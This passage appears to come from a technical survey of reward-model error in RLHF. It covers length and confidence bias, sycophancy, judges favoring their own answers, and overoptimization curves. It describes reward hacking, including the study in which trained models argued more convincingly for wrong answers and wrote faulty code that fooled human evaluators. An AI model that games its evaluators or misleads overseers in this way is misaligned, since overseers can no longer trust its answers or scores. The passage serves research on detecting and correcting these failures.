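In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the average utility of the selected answers shrinks as t^(−k). The density of V is exp(−v), and the chance of an error above x given V = v is exp(−v(x^k − 1)). Their product is exp(−v·x^k), so among answers with errors above x, V has an exponential distribution with mean x^(−k). At high thresholds nearly all of the score U is error, so selecting on U gives almost the same result as selecting on error.

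The error in this example is biased, because bad answers are also overrated more on average, but unequal accuracy alone is enough to produce the result. For k = 1, the average error at quality v is 1 + 1/v. Subtracting it leaves an error with mean zero and standard deviation 1/v. This error exceeds x with probability exp(−vx − 1). Multiplying by exp(−v) as before shows that the average of V among answers with errors above x is 1/(1 + x), which also goes to zero as x grows.

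V shrinks faster for larger k, even though the tail is lighter, because a larger k means an answer must be worse to get a large error. The chance of an error above 10 is at least 37% only if v is below 1/(10^k − 1), which is about 0.11 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi's explanation starts from small errors, which are more probable under a lighter tail and go with better answers.

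The difference in speed disappears if we select a fixed share of answers instead of fixing the threshold. The share of answers with errors above x is x^(−k), and the average utility of those answers is also x^(−k). The 1% of answers with the largest errors therefore have an average utility of 0.01 for any k, and selecting them takes 4.6 nats.

### Why a small KL divergence still limits the harm

The low-KL policies that exploit heavy tails do little damage even in this example. With k = 2, a policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 exactly 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and raises the average error by about 20. Those answers have almost no value, but they make up only 1% of the output, so average utility falls from 1 to 0.99.

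Even a policy designed to make answers worse could not do much more harm at so small a divergence. Tilting the reference policy toward low values lowers the average of V with the least divergence. For an exponential V with mean 1, lowering the average to m requires at least m − 1 − log m nats, so 0.08 nats can lower it to about 0.65 but no further. By Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 2, a small divergence cannot lower the average of any light-tailed utility by much, because disastrous answers are too rare under the reference policy for such a small change to make them common enough to matter.

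A light tail in V protects against harm only if it is the lower tail. An exponential V meets this condition because it cannot fall below zero. If the answers with errors above 1,000 had true utilities near −1,000, the same 1% of the output would lower average true utility by about 10.

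## Judges who favor length

A judge's errors can favor good answers at first and come to favor bad ones as a model is trained on its scores, and the best-documented case is a bonus for length. Where longer answers are usually better, the bonus goes mostly to good answers. But training makes answers longer, and at some point the extra length makes them worse while the bonus keeps growing.

### A model in which length helps up to a point

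Let L be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations above or below the reference policy's average for the prompt, and suppose that L is standard normal. Quality, error and score are

V = L − L²/4, X = 2L, U = 3L − L²/4.

Completing the square gives V = 1 − (L − 2)²/4, so the best answers are two standard deviations longer than average and have a quality of 1. The same step gives U = 9 − (L − 6)²/4, so the score is highest at six standard deviations above the average length, where quality is −3.

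Only 2.3% of the reference policy's answers are longer than the best length. Among the rest, longer answers are better and also get a larger bonus. Quality V and error X have variances of 1.125 and 4 and a covariance of 2, so their correlation is +0.94. The score has a correlation of 0.98 with quality, so a developer who checked the score on these answers would think it excellent.

The tilted policy multiplies the normal density of L by exp(η(3L − L²/4)). The exponent is still quadratic in L, so length stays normal, with

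mean μ = 6η/(2 + η) and variance s² = 2/(2 + η).

Average quality is μ − (μ² + s²)/4. Training on V itself would give the same variance but a mean only a third as large.

| η | Mean length | Correlation of V and X | Average U | Average V | Average V without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.94 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.78 | 3.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
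| 2 | 3 | −0.89 | 6.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.98 | 7.92 | −0.08 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 6 | −1 | 9 | −3 | 1 |

The covariance of error and quality under the tilted policy is 2s²(1 − μ/2), which turns negative when the mean length μ passes 2. Mean quality keeps rising slightly beyond that point, because its rate of change also includes the variance of V, and peaks at 0.84 near η = 1.06. The formula for jointly normal quality and error gives a steady gain of about 3.1 per unit of η.

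At a fixed penalty weight, the bias helps as long as η is below 2, because it moves the policy toward the best length faster. At η = 2, the biased policy has a mean length of 3 and the unbiased one a mean length of 1, which are equally far from the best length. But the bias also increases the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. At η = 0.5, the biased policy is 0.73 nats from the reference policy and has a quality of 0.64. Training on V would have reached a quality of 0.69 at the same distance.

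### How much of the early gains came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. The study trained Llama-7B, a small early open model, on three sets of preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) with human judgments of long answers to open questions, from 203 to 257 with votes on answers at the technical site Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 with automatically labeled dialogues.

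The team then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvements within bins made up 2% of the total gain in reward for the open questions, 53% for Stack Exchange and 27% for the dialogues. The rest came from giving longer answers. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after. With a stronger KL penalty, which made the lengths overlap more, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

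In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges compared the resulting answers with the original model's.

| Method | Open questions | Stack Exchange | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
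| Longest of eight original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

These judges may favor length, but that cannot be the whole explanation. On the open questions and the dialogues, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than length-only training did, yet they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers by adding description. Under the length model, training may have stopped at a point where extra length still helped.

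The preference data favored length only mildly, with the longer answer winning 56%, 60% and 63% of the comparisons in the three data sets. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on average. The most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Most of what the reward models learned may therefore have come from a few easy examples in which length predicted the label.

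### Length and format in newer judges

Training can still greatly lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of the open model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Another run, which rescaled the rewards to discourage needless length, raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement was possible without the extra text.

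A correlation between score and length doesn't by itself show bias. *PIKA* (2025) compared five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.31. The preferred answer was the longest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main factor in the scores. These figures could result from a judge's bias toward length or from longer answers being somewhat better.

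A better test changes the length and keeps the content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena to be wordier, then rewrite the wordy versions to undo the change. They compared the two rewrites so that traces of rewriting would not distinguish one from the other. Three people judged each pair. The team ran similar tests for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and compared the majority human preference with the preferences of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

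The models preferred the wordier answer about 60% of the time. Across the five traits, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the pairs. The traits had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked these traits when the content was held constant, while the reward model favored them.

Lists were an exception. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs. People had also chosen the list in 65.5% of the relevant comparisons in the models' training data. A strong preference for a format is an error only to the extent that it exceeds the format's value to readers.

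*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models on two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer contained filler, and in the other, the shorter answer was missing some content. A judge that responded only to length would prefer the longer answer in both. Three judges leaned toward the padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, and preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude leaned slightly against padding, at −0.12, and preferred the complete answer 96% of the time. Most of the judges with reported figures recognized completeness but also overvalued length, as the length model assumes.

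Some newer reward models are biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words. The correct answers averaged 171 words in a concise version and 477 in a wordy one. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes preferred the wrong one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

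One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalized wordiness when correctness was held fixed, but its scores still had a correlation of +0.27 with length on a general benchmark. A correction based on that correlation would have made the model's bias against wordiness worse.

### The corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token. It assumes the judge's bonus is the same for every extra token. Singhal and colleagues found penalties hard to use. Training with them failed to improve the reward on two of three data sets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF answers only 44% of the time.

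The bonus may also level off or vary with length, so *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small additional model to fit a curve. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it, which requires no new labels or retraining and works with a few hundred scored answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this method raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether they pick the better of two answers. The method assumes that true quality does not, on average, vary with length.

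The correction can also go wrong when developers estimate it from answers to many prompts at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* applied this calibration to five reward models and used them for best-of-n sampling. Across all prompts from a chat benchmark, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five models ended with positive correlations, and the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one of them. As in Landesberg's study, figures pooled across prompts did not reliably reflect differences within prompts.

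*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality within the reward model. The model gives each answer two scores, and their sum is trained to predict the preference labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. An additional loss term pushes the first score to correlate with length as strongly as possible and the second to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the first score and train the language model on the second. This method assumes that true quality is uncorrelated with length in the training data.

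The second number had almost no correlation with length (−0.03), and accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar answer lengths, human raters preferred the resulting language models to ones trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. But the correction was incomplete. People had preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs, and the new score matched their choice in 82.4% of those pairs but only 45.4% of the others. It therefore ranked the longer answer first in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. Pooling is again the likely explanation, because the loss measures the correlation across a batch containing many prompts.

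Fein and colleagues instead edit the network's internal activity. They take the difference between the average activations for wordy and concise correct answers, and remove that direction before the network computes its score. The method assumes that a single direction captures most of the preference for length, and that wordiness adds no quality when answers are equally correct. It can correct a bias toward either long or short answers. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on a chat benchmark. On mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

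A different correction applies to comparisons between whole language models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the judge's choices with

P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(ΔL/SD(ΔL)) + ψγ),

where θ is the model's overall advantage, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, γ is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ measures how strongly that difficulty affects the model. The tanh function makes the effect of length level off for large differences. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the prompts gives a length-controlled win rate.

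Before this correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between win rates and human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with so few models the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers had equal length. It treats any effect of length on the judge's choice as unwanted, including any that comes from useful content. They also showed how someone could exploit it. When they cut all but GPT-4's strongest answers down to a few characters, its ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed many of the losses to length. Limiting the size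 of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

Developers can also add training pairs that teach a reward model to ignore a trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer had the trait, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and kept the original label. The label is still correct unless the trait makes the losing answer better than the winner. However, the trait appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, so a reward model may learn to penalize it.

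The results partly support this. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already preferred lists about as often as people did and now preferred them less often than people did.

### Whether removing length also removes quality

Length carries information about quality, so removing its whole effect can make a reward model less useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides judged quality into desirability, which includes correctness and is independent of length, and the amount of information, which depends on length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the open-question data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to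 chance. Some of that loss may be harmless, because if the human labels overvalue length, a corrected reward model should disagree with them more often.

The length model shows how large the loss in quality can be. Under the reference policy, the slope of score on length is 3, so a penalty of 3L removes the correlation. The corrected score is −L²/4, which is highest for answers of average length, although the best answers are longer.

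| Penalty | Average V at η = 1 | Average V at η = 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | −0.08 | −3 |
| 1.5L | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 2L | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3L | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0 |

At η = 4, removing all of the correlation with length gives exactly the same average quality as no correction. Answers average two standard deviations too short with the correction and two standard deviations too long without it.

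A developer can meet the objection by estimating length's own effect on quality and removing only what the judge adds to it. Under the reference policy, the slope on length is 3 for the judge's score and 1 for quality, so subtracting 2 points per unit of length recovers V exactly. As training lengthens the answers, the slopes fall to 3 − μ/2 and 1 − μ/2, but their difference stays at 2, so a correction estimated before training remains right in this model. If the judge's bonus were not linear in length, the developer would have to estimate it again at the new lengths.

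Trying several penalties and keeping the one that gives the best answers does not measure the bias. In the model, the best choice is no penalty at η = 1 and 1.5L at η = 4, because a remaining bonus can make up for weak optimization. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends such trials for the narrower purpose of checking an existing penalty. If a smaller penalty improves the answers, the original was too large. If every penalty makes them worse, the correction is probably removing something useful.

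Estimating the effect on quality requires a measure of quality independent of the judge. Fein and colleagues used problems with known answers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judgments of rewritten pairs. "Length's own effect" remains ambiguous under either method, because an answer can become longer through added steps or padding. A regression on ordinary answers attributes to length the effect of the content that usually comes with it, so it will overestimate the benefit of length if training mostly adds padding. A test with padded rewrites leaves out that content and will underestimate the benefit if training adds useful steps.

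Length penalties can also affect a model's accuracy and confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model with and without a penalty, using four random seeds each. Without a penalty, answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, though training limited them to 256. A penalty of eight points per hundred tokens shortened them to 170. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% (95% interval: 29% to 52%), and the model became more confident. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

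The reward model in this experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, already penalized wordiness in the mathematics test, so the penalty may have strengthened an existing bias against length. *Reward Bias Substitution* also surveyed 30 published corrections for reward model biases. None was published with enough information about the trained models' other traits to show that it had removed a bias instead of shifting it to another trait.

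## Judges who favor confidence, and error that changes with the policy

Many judges give higher scores to answers that sound confident. Training on those scores makes a language model sound more confident, so the judges overrate its new answers more than its old ones. A developer who compares average scores before and after training mistakes the extra overrating for improvement.

### Error that differs between the groups compared

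Measurement error is differential if, at a given true value, its distribution differs between the groups being compared. Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, examined an experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which a national forum randomly assigned discussion leaders to 148 groups. The experimenters wanted to know whether leaders pulled their groups toward their own policy preferences, but they asked the leaders about those preferences a week after the meetings. By then, some leaders might have adopted their group's view, or claimed to share it to look effective. Reported preferences would then match the groups' decisions even if the leaders had no influence.

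Classical error in measuring a suspected cause makes the cause's effect look smaller, while differential error can make it look larger. Imai and Yamamoto also note that error can depend on the true value without being differential. If all workers under-report high earnings to the same degree, the error is non-classical, but it isn't differential in a comparison between two groups of workers.

In reward training, the mismeasured variable is the outcome, not the cause. Deutschmann and Tjernström describe such a case, from a field experiment in Kenya, in *Measurement error, validation data, and program evaluation*. GPS measurements showed that farmers misreported how much land they cultivated, but those in the treatment group did so less on average. The treatment's estimated effect on log maize output was 0.36 (about 43%) with the GPS data, but only 0.16 (about 17%) with the farmers' own reports.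 The difference of −0.20 is the treatment's effect on the error.

For reward models, the treatment is training, and the same arithmetic gives

E_π[U] − E_π0[U] = (E_π[V] − E_π0[V]) + (E_π[X] − E_π0[X]).

The measured improvement is the true improvement plus the change in average error between the two policies, so error with the same average under both cancels out. Differential error, whose average changes with the policy, can hide a real improvement, as it did in Kenya, or make one appear when there is none.

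### Why a fixed judge's errors change with training

A reward model's errors can become differential even if the network itself never changes. For each prompt, the tilted policy leaves the calibration curve, E[V | U = u], as it was, but it changes E[X | V = v], the average error at a given quality. Among answers of the same quality, the tilt favors the ones that the judge overrates most:

pη(x | v) = p0(x | v)·exp(ηx)/E0[exp(ηX) | V = v].

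The average error at quality v therefore rises with η at the rate Varη(X | V = v). Unless all answers of that quality have the same error, this rate is positive, and the judge overrates them more on average after training than before.

Even error that is classical under the reference policy becomes differential in this way. In the earlier example with independent errors of −1 and +1, training at η = 1 raises the average error from 0 to 0.76 at both levels of quality.

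The average error over all answers need not rise, because training also changes how common each level of quality is. The earlier network detects length but not mistakes, and scores each answer at the average quality of its length group. A short correct answer and a long answer with a mistake both have quality 2, but their errors are −1 and +1. At η = 1 the long one becomes 7.4 times as likely as the short one, so the average error at that quality rises to 0.76. But the long correct answer, which the network underrates, also becomes more common, so the errors cancel across all answers. The average score and the average quality both rise from 2 to 2.76. In general, if a score always equals the average quality of the answers that receive it, the measured improvement is correct at every η.

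This is true only of the exact optimum. Actual training adjusts a network's weights, and the easiest way to earn a bonus for confidence may be to confidently word answers the model would otherwise have hedged. Confident answers would then be right less often, and a calibration curve estimated on the reference policy would no longer apply.

### How strongly judges favor confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either authoritatively or cautiously. The models produced 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

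Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may have reason to be assertive, so the crowdworkers' error checks are better evidence of bias. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

Reward models show the same preference when only the stated confidence changes. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers from a standard benchmark, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When the same answer appeared with both, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether the answer was the better or worse of its original pair.

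Newer reward models still have the bias. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and scored them with five reward models, including the leader of a current benchmark. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

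General-purpose language models used as judges also respond to tone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate answer more assertive shifted verdict probabilities by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline method. Prompting the judges differently reduced the shift to 2 points or less, so at least some of this bias is avoidable.

The use of confident wording also varies by language. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), strengthening phrases made up 80% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty in Mandarin and 42% in English, while weakening phrases made up 59% in Japanese. A judge with a fixed bonus for confidence would therefore score Mandarin answers higher than equally good Japanese ones. That would distort comparisons across languages, but not the tilted policy, as long as all the answers to a prompt are in one language.

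### Whether confident answers were better to begin with

A bonus for confidence can raise or lower true utility, depending on whether confident answers are right more often. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 3 points, a hedged right answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1, and a confident wrong answer 0. Fein and colleagues propose the same order. Half of the reference policy's answers are confident, and 40% are right. The judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and adds two points for confidence. At η = 1, the share of confident answers rises to 88% and the judge's average score rises by 0.76.

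| Right answers before training | Effect of training | Average V before | Average V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of confident, 40% of hedged | Exact optimum | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| 60% of confident, 20% of hedged | Exact optimum | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 60% of confident, 20% of hedged | Only the wording changes | 1.50 | 1.22 |

In the last row, the model adds confident wording without becoming more accurate, so 40% of its answers are right whether or not they sound confident. The developer sees the same rise in score in all three cases.

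Stated confidence seems to have tracked correctness only weakly before reward training. Leng and colleagues asked two models that had not yet gone through RLHF to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The AUC, which is the probability that a right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one (counting ties as half), ranged from about 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.65.

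Hosking and colleagues found signs of the opposite relation. When they checked the answers themselves, those written under the cautious instruction contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, but crowdworkers believed they contained more. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. This finding may not conflict with the earlier one, since a model's stated confidence in a one-line answer is different from the tone of a whole text.

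Two studies also found verbal hedges unreliable. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) concluded that phrases such as "probably" are a poor guide to whether a model is right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same phrase accompanied very different levels of internal confidence on different data sets. All of these figures pool many questions, so they don't show whether the more confident answers to a single question are right more often than the others.

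After RLHF, the models that Leng and colleagues tested mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale. The effect on calibration is less clear. Llama 3 8B's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in nine of twelve tests, although the paper's summary says that ordinary reward training made calibration worse. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Before and after training, the error nearly equaled the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model had claimed near-certainty every time. The error therefore fell because the model became more accurate, without its confidence scores becoming more informative.

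Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor confidence only when it is warranted. They attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked which label each reward model preferred. The correlation between the preferred label and whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer was at most 0.35, and it was close to zero for two of the five models.

### Agreement with the user

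Judges also tend to favor answers that agree with the user, a bias called sycophancy. Agreement is often a sign of quality, because users are often right. But when a prompt contains a false belief, every answer that endorses it is wrong, so a bonus for agreement favors the worse answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate what the tilted policy does in this case. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that endorse the user's mistake, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(ηU) among the endorsing and the correcting answers. Training changes the share by

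p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z.

Weak optimization makes the model endorse the mistake more often if answers that endorse it score higher on average than answers that don't, and less often if they score lower. The change is small when the model almost never endorses the mistake, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero, where p is the probability of endorsement. Strong optimization can make endorsement more common even when endorsing answers have the lower average, if a few of them score very high.

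The bias can come from the preference labels. Even if judges favor agreement in most comparisons, the reward model may learn to favor correction, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the learned gap is the average of the log-odds. If judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the log-odds are about +0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth, so the average is negative.

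To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then applied best-of-n sampling to another model's answers. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answer more likely to endorse the mistake on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less likely on the rest. The share of prompts with a biased reward does not measure how much sycophancy training would add, because the experimenters forced an even split between endorsing and correcting answers, and a real model's split might be very different.

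Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time. The newer models generally did better than the oldest, but one of them agreed 58% of the time. Removing a single direction from the network's internal activity had helped with hedging and length. Here, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

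Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias depends on who judges the answers. A rater who wrote the prompt may hold the mistaken belief it contains, and so prefer the answer that confirms it. They predict that reward models trained on data from such raters will be more sycophantic than those trained on data from independent raters, but they have not tested this.

### When the writer learns to persuade the judge

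Differential error can also arise when the writer learns what a particular judge fails to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this error in human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice, using two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of such arguments. They also trained a small coding model to solve programming problems, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests.

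Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. Training barely improved correctness, but the evaluators approved the answers more often afterward.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
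|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column comes close to measuring differential error directly. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so correctness is the same and only the policy differs. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

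Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training setup caused much of it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so under these conditions a model could only learn to sound right.

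Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer Llama model, full passages and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing information problem, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the specific reward, or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the prompts were cut off.

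Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model because people with little time can't check long sources either. The human error rates still show that people's errors can depend heavily on which policy wrote an answer, but the critique makes the experiment weak evidence about developers whose models and judges have the information they need.

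### When the judge favors its own answers

Language models acting as judges may also favor text from particular writers, especially themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Comparing rankings of the same answer is a better test than counting how often a judge picks its own, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so they were probably responding to the text itself. Labels can still matter in other settings. Studies cited in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that judges gave the most credit to text labeled as an expert's, less to text labeled as an ordinary person's, and the least to text labeled as a language model's.

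*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for some apparent self-preference. A model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard and also to judge answers to those questions badly, so it may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. The paper proposes measuring how often the judge votes for a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability, and counting as bias only the votes for its own wrong answers in excess of that rate. The medical study's comparison with outside judges does not rule out this explanation, because those judges may have been better at spotting the error.

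Part of judges' self-preference seems to come from style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges with three other models and found that answer style and the judge's own training data both affected self-preference. Fein and colleagues found something similar in reward models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The correlation between typicality and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

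If a judge gave the same bonus to all of a model's answers to a prompt, the bonus would cancel in training. It would still inflate that model's results against competitors. But the bonus may be larger for answers that the model is more likely to write. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that link self-preference to how probable a text is under the judge's own model. Suppose that the judge is the reference policy itself and adds k·log π0(y) to the true utility of answer y. The tilted policy is then

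π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + ηk)·exp(ηV(y)).

With k = 0.1 and η = 5, the exponent is 1.5, so an answer that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes 2.8 times as likely. Training on such a judge's scores concentrates the output on answers the model was already more likely to give, even when others are just as good.

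## What measured training curves show

If true quality and error are jointly normal, the average true utility V of the tilted policy rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, so a plot of V against d is a straight line. Most measured curves bend, and they often turn down. A bend means either that quality and error are not jointly normal or that the optimizer does not produce the tilted policy.

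A fall in average utility is more informative. When the error is independent of quality, optimizing harder never lowers the tilted policy's average utility, so a fall means that either the error depends on quality or the optimizer has departed from the tilted policy.

A straight line doesn't show that the error is independent, because in the normal case dependence changes only the slope.

Best-of-n sampling differs too little from the tilted policy to matter here. With normally distributed scores, it achieves 91% of the tilted policy's gain at the same KL divergence for n = 2 and 94% for n = 1,000, so its line bends very slightly upward.

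### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues needed far more human labels than they could afford, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward, as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever had the higher gold reward, set 10% aside for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against these proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

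The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Its gain R fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted for each proxy, and β is not the penalty weight. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold reward well. The second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

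The formulas imply different rates of decline after the peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Since KL is d², the gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula has the same form as the approximation A·√KL + B·KL that Choi and colleagues derived for small divergences, with α = A and β = −B. It fits up to 10 nats, and the theory does not explain why such a simple curve fits at divergences that large.

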